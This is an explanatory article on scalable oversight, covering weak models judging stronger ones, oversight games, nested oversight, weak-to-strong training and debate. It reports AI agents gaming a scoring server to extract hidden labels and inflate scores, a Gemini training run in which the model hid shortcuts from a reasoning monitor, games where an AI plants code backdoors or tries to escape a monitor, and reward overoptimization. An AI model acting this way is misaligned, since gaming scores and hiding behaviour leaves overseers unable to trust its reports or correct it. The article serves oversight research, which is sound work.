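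A developer can also choose a weaker model to supervise. On one set of fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to discard solutions it judged wrong, the difference shrank to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's errors. Where mistakes have serious consequences, a company might prefer a slightly weaker model if its supervisor can catch more of that model's errors.

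### Why one ability score is not enough

On average, a general benchmark would indicate the gap fairly well without these tests. Across all the problems that Zhou and colleagues used, models that solved more of them also judged solutions more accurately.

Accuracy as a judge rose steadily with ability on problems of medium difficulty, but it stalled at about 65 per cent on hard maths problems, and on hard logic problems the judges did worse than chance. GPT-4o was little better than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B at filtering the strongest models' solutions, because neither caught many errors. The same fifteen models served as solvers and judges, so the experiment doesn't show how well a judge much more capable than the best solver would have done.

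A supervisor's ability can also matter less than what it has been told to look for. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) studied a service that holds personal details for many customers. The monitor reads one exchange, in which a customer asks an assistant for a detail, and must block the reply if the detail belongs to someone else. When the assistant gives a plausible address, nothing in the exchange shows whose it is, but "O+" given as a delivery address is obviously a mistake.

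In Xu's formula for the limit, a monitor that reads a single record can have a balanced accuracy of at most ½ + ½*T*, where *T* (the total variation distance) measures how much the records of good and bad cases differ. *T* ranges from 0, when the two kinds of record look exactly alike and even a perfect reader does no better than a coin toss, to 1, when they never look alike and a perfect score is possible.

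In the experiment, nine models read records in which every leaked detail was of the wrong kind, so a perfect score was possible. A 20-line program achieved it, but the models averaged 61 per cent. They fell short by 30 to 49 points. The size of the shortfall showed no clear relation to general ability, although a sample of nine models could reveal only a strong relation. When Xu told the models to check whether the detail was of the right kind, their average rose from 59 to 84 per cent. A developer who had seen only the first result might have switched to a stronger monitor when a better instruction would have helped more.

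Xu's project also shows how a test can go wrong. Two leading models checked an earlier version of the test and approved all 40 scenarios. A simple statistical check then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, which gave the monitors a clue they should not have had. Correcting this flaw overturned three of Xu's findings. A developer who uses AI to build a test for an AI supervisor needs a way to check the test that doesn't rely on another model's opinion.

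### Oversight as a game

General ability is still useful for planning, provided the developer first measures how it translates into skill at a particular kind of oversight. Engels and his co-authors measured this by treating oversight as a game between a guard, which tries to prevent harm, and an opponent, which tries to get past the guard. They had up to fourteen models play both roles against one another and recorded how often each guard won.

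From these results they gave every model two Elo ratings for each game, one as guard and one as opponent. An Elo rating is a score, taken from chess, whose difference between two players predicts how often each wins. If the guard has rating *G* and the opponent has rating *H*, the guard's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

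The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They proposed that skill at a game, plotted against general ability, forms a sloping line with a plateau at each end. Below some level of general ability, a player can't play properly and small improvements make no difference, as with toddlers at chess. Skill then rises in a straight line until the player has mastered the game and further ability adds nothing, as with noughts and crosses. The slope of the rising section is how many points of game rating a model gains for each point of general rating.

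They first tried this on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings roughly followed the predicted shape. The researchers then tested four games closer to real oversight, fitting only as many parts of the line as the data supported.

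In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, acting as the guard, picks one. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers act as the guards and try to identify and vote out a secret enemy among them. In Backdoor Code, the opponent adds a hidden fault to a program that must still pass its ordinary tests, and the guard must say whether the program contains one. In Wargames, a role-played story, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the story and decides the outcome.

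| Game | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Flat | 9.4% |

The slopes matter because they determine which side benefits when both improve. In Debate, more capable judges earned higher ratings on the main set of questions, but more capable debaters did not. On another set, neither side's rating changed much. In Backdoor Code, the opponent gained far more than the guard. This is less alarming than it looks, because the stronger models were mainly better at writing hidden faults that worked. The guard was no more likely to miss a working fault when a stronger model had written it.

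This last finding seems to conflict with the evidence that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. But Zhou and colleagues studied errors that models made while trying to get the work right, whereas Engels and his co-authors asked for deliberate faults. A model that is good at a task isn't necessarily good at hiding sabotage in it. The faults were also simple enough that people would often have found them obvious, so a harder version of the experiment might have separated the strong models from the weak.

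A favourable slope doesn't guarantee success either. In Wargames, the guard's performance improved with ability and the opponent's didn't, yet the estimated success rate was the lowest of the four because the guard started so far behind. Debate's 51.7 per cent is barely above the 50 per cent a judge would get by picking a side at random, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games.

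The researchers projected the win rates in the last column by extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so no guard faced an opponent 400 points above it. The researchers also assumed that neither side would reach its upper plateau and that the guard would close the gap in whatever number of steps worked best.

### Several small steps instead of one large one

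Nested oversight splits the gap between the supervisor and the model it supervises into smaller steps. Each model that is successfully supervised then supervises the next, stronger one. Each step is easier than supervising across the whole gap at once, but the method works only if every step succeeds.

The formula is simplest when both slopes are 1, so that each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. It uses two gaps between the first guard and the final opponent. The general gap is the difference in their general ratings, and the domain gap is how far the opponent's game rating exceeds the guard's. With *n* equal steps, the opponent's lead at every step is

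*d* = domain gap − general gap + (general gap / *n*),

and the chance that all the steps succeed is

*P* = [1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))]^*n*.

Suppose the general gap is 500 and the domain gap is 300. With one step, the opponent leads by 300 − 500 + 500 = 300 points, and the guard wins about 15 per cent of the time. Two steps reduce the lead to 300 − 500 + 250 = 50 points. The guard's chance of winning each contest rises to 42.9 per cent, and its chance of winning both is 0.429², or about 18.4 per cent.

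| Steps | Opponent's lead at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | −75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |

The second step helps because it removes most of the opponent's lead. Each further step improves the guard's odds in each contest by less and adds another contest that the guard could lose. In this example, a guard facing an opponent of equal general ability leads by 200 points and wins 76 per cent of the time. No step can be safer than that, however finely the developer divides the gap, so a long enough chain is almost certain to fail somewhere.

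The best number of steps therefore depends on how much the game favours the guard. If the general gap stays at 500 but the final opponent's game rating is 300 points below the first guard's, one step succeeds 85 per cent of the time and three steps succeed 93 per cent of the time. If the domain gap is at least as large as the general gap, one step is best, because an opponent of equal general ability is then at least as strong in the game as the guard, and the guard has at most an even chance of winning each extra contest.

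Even a 93 per cent success rate would be poor for oversight of a system that could do serious harm. Engels and his co-authors compare such rates with American safety limits for nuclear reactors, which allow less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. They also point out that oversight has to succeed repeatedly. If a single failure meant losing control for good, a 1 per cent risk of failure in each round would make that loss more likely than not within 69 rounds.

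The formula multiplies the chances at each step as if the results were independent. If the steps tended to succeed or fail together, the chain could do better than the formula predicts. With two steps at 42.9 per cent each, the chance of winning both could be as high as 42.9 per cent. But a fault that the guard misses at one step might also make the next guard less likely to succeed. The experiments covered only single steps, so they can't show which effect is larger.

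A more serious simplification is to treat a model as trustworthy once it has lost a contest to its supervisor. Catching the fault a model hid in one program doesn't remove whatever led it to plant the fault, or show that it would be a trustworthy monitor. Anthropic made Opus 4.6 a monitor after a separate assessment of its goals and its ability to deceive. A real chain would need a similar assessment at every link, and each one would add to the vetting delay.

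The researchers also ran most of the games between February and April 2025, with models no stronger than that spring's version of GPT-4o, so lines fitted to today's guards and opponents may be quite different. They prompted the opponents to play misbehaving AIs, and an AI that can describe an escape in a story may be unable to carry one out. A developer can reuse the method by fitting new lines to its own models and tasks, but shouldn't rely on the percentages.

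### How much checking a weaker judge can save

All of these measurements need ground truth, which becomes scarce as models improve. To use fewer expert labels, a developer can have the older model mark most of the new model's work, pay experts to mark a small sample, and use that sample to correct the older model's errors. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this method helps little when developers most need it. If the older model is no more accurate than the new one, it can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts it gives.

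Without correction, a weaker judge can even rank better models in the wrong order. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets everything right that the judge does, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. The best model disagrees with the judge most often, so the judge gives it the lowest mark. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3-70B to mark ten leading models on MMLU, the ranking was badly out of order, even though the judge answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly.

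To correct the judge's score, the developer compares the judge with the experts on the same sample. Suppose a judge approves 85 per cent of correct answers and rejects 85 per cent of wrong ones, and the new model is right 90 per cent of the time. The judge will approve about 78 per cent of the model's answers. Experts who mark a random sample find that the judge's figure is about 12 points too low, and the developer adds that difference to the judge's score on the full set. The result is right on average, but its precision still depends on the size of the experts' sample.

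The best version of this method gives the judge's verdicts more weight the more closely they follow the truth. Its benefit is equivalent to multiplying the number of expert labels by at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. In the example, *ρ*² is about 0.26, so the multiplier is about 1.35. A developer who would have needed 1,000 expert labels without the judge still needs about 740 with it.

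Dorner and colleagues first prove that no other unbiased method, meaning one whose estimates are right on average, can beat this multiplier. They then prove that *ρ*² can't exceed one half when the judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates, so the multiplier can't exceed 2.

Even an accurate judge is subject to the limit, as an extreme case shows. Suppose a model's answers and a judge's verdicts on them are each right 99 per cent of the time. In 10,000 answers, the model and the judge each make 100 mistakes. If the judge catches all the model's mistakes, its own 100 errors are false alarms, so only half of its 200 alarms are genuine. A judge that missed some of the model's mistakes would be even less useful.

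The theorem assumes that the experts label a random sample, that every output is either right or wrong, and that the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time. It also assumes that the method uses only the verdicts and the labels, with no information about which questions the judge is likely to get wrong. Most importantly, comparing the judge's accuracy with the model's makes sense only if judging the task is about as hard as doing it. Where judging is much easier, an older model may judge more accurately than the new model performs, in which case the limit no longer applies.

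How much this helps depends on how good the judge is. For the correction method above, Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model can make the expert labels worth up to four times as many. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict improves the results somewhat, but the twofold limit still holds for this method when the judge is weaker than the evaluated model. Choosing the sample more cleverly also helped little in their tests of leading models.

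In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test in which experts compare chatbots' replies, the best possible multiplier from plain verdicts was below two in almost every case, and often far below on MMLU. The exception came when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

A developer that knew the judge's recall and false-positive rate could correct the score with fewer new labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both rates into the estimate and lets them vary between kinds of output. But the rates have to hold for the model under test, and *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that they can change between agents. Every new release may therefore need its own expert labels.

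The theorem limits how much effort the judge can save a developer in estimating the new model's overall success rate, but not how useful the judge can be as a monitor, where people check its alarms and each genuine one is worth having. In the extreme case above, a person who read the 200 answers the judge flagged would find all 100 of the model's mistakes without reading the other 9,800.

The limit also applies to human judges. If a new model is more accurate than the reviewers a company hires, the company can no longer treat the reviewers' judgments as ground truth and has to correct them against a smaller set of labels from better experts.

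## Training a newer model on an older model's judgements

A weaker model's judgements save a developer little effort in measuring a new model, but they may still be good enough to train it. A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels often ends up more accurate than the labels. Researchers call this "weak-to-strong generalization", and they call the weaker model the "teacher" and the stronger one the "student".

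To measure the effect, they use tasks with known answers:

1. They train a weak model, the teacher, on some of the correct answers.
2. The teacher labels new questions and gets some of them wrong.
3. A strong model, the student, trains on the teacher's labels.
4. A second copy of the strong model trains on the correct labels for the same questions.

The second copy's score is the ceiling, the best that anyone could expect of the student. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the teacher and the ceiling that the student covers:

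PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 72 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student scores the same as its teacher, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than its teacher. Developers can use the PGR to compare training methods on work they can mark, but they can't calculate it for work that nobody can mark, where they would most need a weak teacher.

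### The founding experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues ran the founding experiment at OpenAI and reported it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used models from the GPT-4 family that had been trained only to predict text. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

The models worked on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language tests rewritten as yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is right. The second was finding the best move in a chess puzzle. The third was predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred, which is what a reward model does.

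| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tests | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises | Rewarding the student's confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, above 0.4 for some small gaps | PGR falls | Training through intermediate models |
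| ChatGPT preferences | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change | Extra training on the text of the replies |

The last row matters most for supervision, because reward models supply the score in later training. Extra training on the replies, without the preferences, raised the PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2. It reached 0.3 to 0.4 only when the researchers also stopped training at the best moment, which they had to find by checking the student against the correct labels.

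The improvement on the language tests came from an added confidence loss, a change to what the student learns to match. Instead of matching the teacher's label alone, the student matches a mixture:

target = (1 − *α*) × teacher's label + *α* × student's own verdict, rounded to yes or no

The weight *α* on the student's own verdict starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 40 per cent chance of being right and the student gives it 90 per cent. The student's estimate rounds to 1, so at full weight the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, which favours yes despite the teacher's low estimate.

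This method raised the median PGR on the language tests from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the smallest teacher trained the largest student. According to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level teacher typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. But the method made small students slightly worse, and it didn't work on the ChatGPT preferences. It also depends on the student's own answers being mostly right, since it would strengthen confident mistakes too.

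Burns and colleagues also tested a form of nested oversight, in which the weakest model taught a slightly larger one, which then taught the next. Using two intermediate models clearly improved results in chess, where training a much larger model directly on the weakest model's judgements worked badly. It helped little on the language tests and not at all on the preference task, where the PGR had not fallen as the gap between the models widened.

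A student can have a high PGR without learning anything from the weak labels, because the formula leaves out how well the student could do the task beforehand. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained OLMo2-13B on multiple-choice answers from a much smaller relative, OLMo2-1B. The teacher scored 43.1 per cent. The student scored 73.8 before training and 74.7 afterwards, and would have scored 81.2 if trained on correct labels. That is a PGR of 0.83, but the student would have had a PGR of 0.81 with no training at all. Uzunoğlu and colleagues prefer to measure from the student's starting score, and by that measure the weak labels produced only 12 per cent of the improvement that correct labels would have. In chess, Burns and colleagues found that some students with very weak teachers played worse than the same models without training.

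### Why a student can beat its teacher

A student can do better than its teacher if it already has the right concept and the labels only need to show which concept to use. Suppose a model has learned enough about code to tell a secure program from an insecure one. It could also sort programs by length, language or style. If the teacher is right 70 per cent of the time, its labels fit security better than they fit length or style, so training on them makes the student rely more on its own concept of security. The student can then correctly judge programs that the teacher mislabelled.

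Burns and colleagues found evidence that training a student on a weaker model's flawed labels made the correct answer easier to find in the student's internal activity. They used correct labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity. The probe scored 72 per cent on average on an untrained student and 78 per cent on one first trained on the weak labels. Training the whole student on correct labels gave 82 per cent.

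The student copies the teacher's errors when they are easy to predict. To test this, researchers made several sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places. Students could largely average out errors scattered at random, because there was no pattern to learn. When all the errors were on the longest questions, students learned the pattern much faster than they learned a real weak model's mistakes.

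In an extreme version, the researchers added the teacher's verdict to every question and asked for the student's own. The student could match every label by repeating the teacher's verdict. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from around 0.8 to about 0.05 with it. The labels were no less accurate than before, so a teacher's accuracy alone can't predict how much a student will gain.

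Longer training also encourages copying. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse before it had seen every example once. On the language tests, stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concluded from theory that the strong model should not train on the weak model's labels for too long, and that the weak model needs to be accurate, with probabilities that match how often it is right.

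Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer a mathematical reason for this rise and stall. In their simplified model, a concept is a direction in space, and the student's error is the distance *r* between its direction and the correct one. Weak labels pull the student towards the correct direction with a strength of at least

*μr*² − *φr*,

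where *μ* describes the pull of the correct signal and *φ* is the largest bias that the teacher's errors can add. This quantity is positive only while *r* is greater than *φ*/*μ*. A student farther away than that keeps improving despite the errors. Once it is closer, the bias may cancel the pull, and more labels from the same teacher need not help. A less biased teacher lowers the limit.

The guarantee holds only if the student starts fairly near the correct direction. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, can bring it close enough. In this theoretical model, a student with random starting values learns nothing useful even from correct labels. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of saved versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models from different points in pretraining. Only the later versions beat their teachers, and the change was fairly sudden.

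Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study how the teacher's labels draw out a concept that the student only partly has. They assume that pretraining has narrowed the concept to a space of *s* dimensions, out of the input's *d*, without identifying the exact direction. The number of examples the student then needs to find that direction grows roughly as *s*^(3/2) and doesn't depend on *d*. If *s* is 100 and *d* is 10,000, the student needs on the order of 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. A learner without that pretraining would need at least on the order of 10,000. The teacher's errors still limit how close the student can get.

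In the same model, the student keeps the other concepts it learned in pretraining, partly because nearly all the training examples concern the target task. Ordinary training on examples of every kind could overwrite concepts that resemble the target. Both theories rely on very small networks or simpler models, and both assume that pretraining has already supplied most of the concept. A developer can't use them to determine whether a real model has a clear concept of honesty or only of what reviewers tend to call honest.

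### Which labels and which teacher to use

Before training, a developer can try to improve the labels, for example by having models debate each answer, or discard those that are probably wrong. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the teacher was most confident about. This helped when the labels were very poor, around 60 per cent accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70 to 80 per cent.

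Uzunoğlu and colleagues had more success by training a small network to estimate, from the teacher's internal activity at the end of an answer, whether the answer was correct. They trained it on one multiple-choice test with known answers, then used it to select among the teacher's answers to five other tests. With Qwen3-0.6B as the teacher, 98 per cent of the selected answers were correct.

Filtering raised OLMo2-13B's score from 73.8 to 80.9 per cent, almost as high as the 81.2 it reached with correct labels. Filtered labels did as well as correct ones in five of eight teacher-student pairs and better in one. The method also helped with hard maths problems, of which the teacher could solve only about 4 per cent. A larger student's score rose from 10.9 to 22.0 per cent with the filtered solutions, compared with 19.6 without filtering and 22.9 with correct labels.

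This filter suits a company that uses its own older model as the teacher, since the company can read that model's internal activity, which it usually can't do with a competitor's model. The filter also needs correct labels from a similar task, and it worked less well when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. The labels it keeps tend to come from easier questions, which may be a weakness on difficult work. When Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles only, the models improved on average but not on the hardest puzzles.

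If several teachers are available, the most accurate one may not be the best choice. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, divide a teacher's errors into those the student can learn and those it filters out. For the simplest kind of student they consider,

student's error = *A* + the part of the teacher's error that the student inherits,

where *A* is the error the student would have made even with correct labels, and all the errors are average squares. Suppose one teacher has an error of 4, of which the student inherits 3, and another has an error of 6, of which the student inherits 1. The second teacher is less accurate, but its student ends up with an error of *A* + 1 instead of *A* + 3.

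The teachers' answers alone can't always show which teacher to use. Li and Cai construct two situations in which all the unlabelled data are identical but the best weighting of the teachers is reversed. A limited number of correct labels can be enough to choose between the weightings. Their proofs cover students whose predictions change in proportion to the labels, so they don't apply to the full training of a large language model.

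Goel and colleagues found that a student model's gain depends on both its teacher's accuracy and how well the two models' abilities complement each other. If a new model shares errors with its immediate predecessor, the predecessor may therefore be a worse teacher than its accuracy suggests. A developer can test this by training small student models on labels from each candidate teacher and comparing the students' accuracy on questions with known answers.

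### AI agents that searched for better methods

Anthropic has also used AI agents to search for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise the PGR. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was the larger Qwen3-4B-Base, and the task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting idea. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. Their workspaces held no correct labels, but the agents could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR in return.

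Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Without the separate starting ideas, the agents soon converged on similar methods and reached a PGR almost three times the researchers' best.

Several of the agents' methods assessed the labels in ways a person can follow. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how often the teacher was wrong on each type of example and combined that estimate with the untrained student's judgements. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, kept examples whose labels agreed with those of similar examples, using the student's internal activity to determine similarity.

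The score of 0.97 overstates the result, because the agents could use the test to choose between methods. Performance on new tasks is better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on new maths tasks and 0.47 on new coding tasks, where the human baseline was about half as high. The second method the researchers tried on these tasks scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its teacher on coding. It relied on the untrained student's own guesses, which were much worse on coding.

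Wen and colleagues also tried the method with the PGR of 0.78 on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew too little information from the model's initial opinions, because they asked it only for a one-letter choice between two replies. This was a single attempt, so it doesn't show whether the agents' other methods would work at that scale.

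The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and had the student choose it without using the teacher.
- On coding, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. They also grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct.
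- Some agents trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the student with the best test score and used it to train the next one.
- Some agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server. An agent would change one answer, leave the rest alone and see whether the PGR rose. It would save this trick for the five answers it was least sure of.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this. They detected and disqualified these entries, but the agents found new tricks after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

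*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, made cheating harder. Agents based on Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery. They submitted trained models to a separate evaluator and never saw the test questions. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read their code and rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. The top method for each fault improved on the untrained model in a test that the agents didn't know about, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods that agents had tuned on only one benchmark did not generalize. The agents and the code monitor were the same model and may share blind spots, so keeping the test hidden is the stronger safeguard.

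### When the student learns to satisfy the judge

The agents were exploiting a score based on correct answers. A score from a weaker model also includes that model's mistakes, and the model being trained can learn to exploit those too. Researchers call this reward overoptimization.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when language models are trained to score highly on a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained language models to score highly on the smaller ones. As this training continued, the scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, while the true score rose, levelled off and then fell.

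For reinforcement learning, in which the student repeatedly tries and receives a score, they fitted the true gain with

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*),

where *d* measures how far training has moved the student from its starting behaviour, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1) and disappears at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β*), about 2.7 times as far from the start. Larger reward models allowed more useful training before the fall. The larger of the two students they compared did not overoptimize noticeably more than the smaller one, but two sizes are too few to show what happens with a wide capability gap.

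This leaves a gap in the evidence from weak-to-strong experiments. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately their reward models judged a fixed set of replies, but didn't train any model to score well on them. A student with a high PGR might judge ordinary replies very well and still overrate some unusual kind of reply that a model trained against it would find. They left this question for future work, and their plan for supervising more capable models assumes either that a little optimization will be enough or that developers can make the judge robust.

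Training can also change what the supervisor sees. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty to a model's chain of thought for taking shortcuts, which are ways of getting a good score without doing the task properly. To estimate the effect, Google examined a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

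During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the decline.

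If shortcuts increased at the same rate as the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth, from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement even though the behaviour was getting worse.

Google cites this as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Such a penalty would harm older supervisors most, because they depend heavily on readable reasoning. The run was small and the figures depend on how Google identified shortcuts, but the comparison with hidden reasoning is fairly convincing evidence of the effect's direction.

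### Honest mistakes and known answers

The main objection to weak-to-strong experiments is that they are too easy. The teachers' mistakes are unintentional, the students have no reason to resist training, and researchers know the correct answers. A developer who needs an older model to train a newer one might have none of these advantages.

Burns and colleagues thought a very capable model would be good at predicting what its human supervisors would say, so it might learn to give that answer instead of the true one. Their student models were poor at imitating their teachers, and the larger students copied fewer of the teachers' errors. The same worry applies to AI teachers, because a new model may have been trained on a great deal of its predecessors' writing and could be much better at predicting an older model's verdicts than the students of 2023 were. The experiment that included the teacher's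 verdict in the question suggests how badly weak labels could work in that case.

They also worried that pretraining had made the tests easier. Internet text contains many questions like those in the tests, with correct human answers, but it may contain no examples of work that people can't do. So they used an old image-recognition model, AlexNet, to teach two newer vision models that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet scored 56.6 per cent. One student reached 60.7, against a ceiling of 63.7, and the other reached 64.2, against 74.9. These are PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42, so a student can beat its teacher without having seen labelled answers in pretraining. But people can recognise the objects in the pictures, so the experiment provides little evidence about concepts that no person has.

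The dependence on known answers is easier to defend, because researchers need correct answers to find out which methods work and can then use those methods where answers are missing. The agents' best method worked on two kinds of task they had not used to develop it, and the filter for weak labels worked on new tests in the same format. The failures on code and on Claude Sonnet 4 are reasons to test a method on work that can be checked against known answers and is as close as possible to the real task. Anthropic hopes that a sufficiently general method could eventually be used to train agents to judge research that has no clear score.

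The objection about honesty has no comparable answer. Choosing a trusted older model as the teacher makes deliberately false labels less likely, but doesn't make the student cooperative. Burns and colleagues assumed that models fresh from pretraining would be intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so would not deceive their trainers. This may be reasonable for a model that has only learned to predict text, but it is much less secure for one trained at length as an agent. A student that knew what its teacher would accept could score well on every label without adopting the behaviour the labels were meant to teach.

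Burns and colleagues suggest that people could consult a student trained on weak labels directly, for instance about whether a piece of code is safe to run, instead of using it as a reward model. This is more cautious because, although the student's mistakes would still matter, no other model would learn to exploit them during training.

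## Helping a weaker supervisor check harder work

A developer can improve weak supervision by giving the supervisor arguments from stronger models, a list of possible faults, smaller pieces to check, the supervised model's reasoning, or better instructions. These aids work only if the supervisor can check them more easily than it can judge the original work unaided.

### Debate over a text the judge cannot see

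In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two strong models debate in front of a weaker judge. A judge that can't find the flaw in a wrong answer may recognise it once the opposing model points it out. If so, a model that lies will tend to lose, and training the models to win should also train them to be truthful.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the idea on QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues had used. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not. Each debate lasted three rounds. Debaters could write up to 150 words per round and quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, some judges had no help and others questioned a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

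| Percentage of answers correct | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48 | 60 |
| One adviser | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| Judge can read the story | 92.5 | 89 or more (earlier study) |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made it less accurate. The debate result is encouraging because training tends to make a model better at winning its judge's approval.

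However, much of the benefit may have come from the quotations. In one of Khan and colleagues' comparisons, judges did better with the verified quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. Finding the right passage would help a monitor facing a record too long to read, but it doesn't show that a judge can follow reasoning beyond its own ability.

### Debate when the judge has the same information

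*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used nine sets of questions to separate the two kinds of help. In some sets only the debaters had the relevant text, while in others, such as maths and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated against itself, and the four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

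Debate helped every judge except Gemma when the text was hidden from the judge. When nothing was hidden and the questions used only text, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Every judge did best when it could read the hidden text. If a supervisor lacks a document it could read, the developer should therefore supply the document rather than rely on debate.

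Debate beat the single adviser throughout, but the single adviser is a weak baseline because it must defend a wrong answer half the time. When the adviser instead argued for the answer it believed, the judge was about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. When a second model argued against that answer, the judge caught many more wrong answers but also rejected some right ones.

A judge model's deference to its adviser comes partly from how developers train the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a GPT-4-Turbo judge with no training for the role agreed with a single adviser 72 per cent of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time. Training the judge on people's verdicts made it more accurate and its confidence more realistic.

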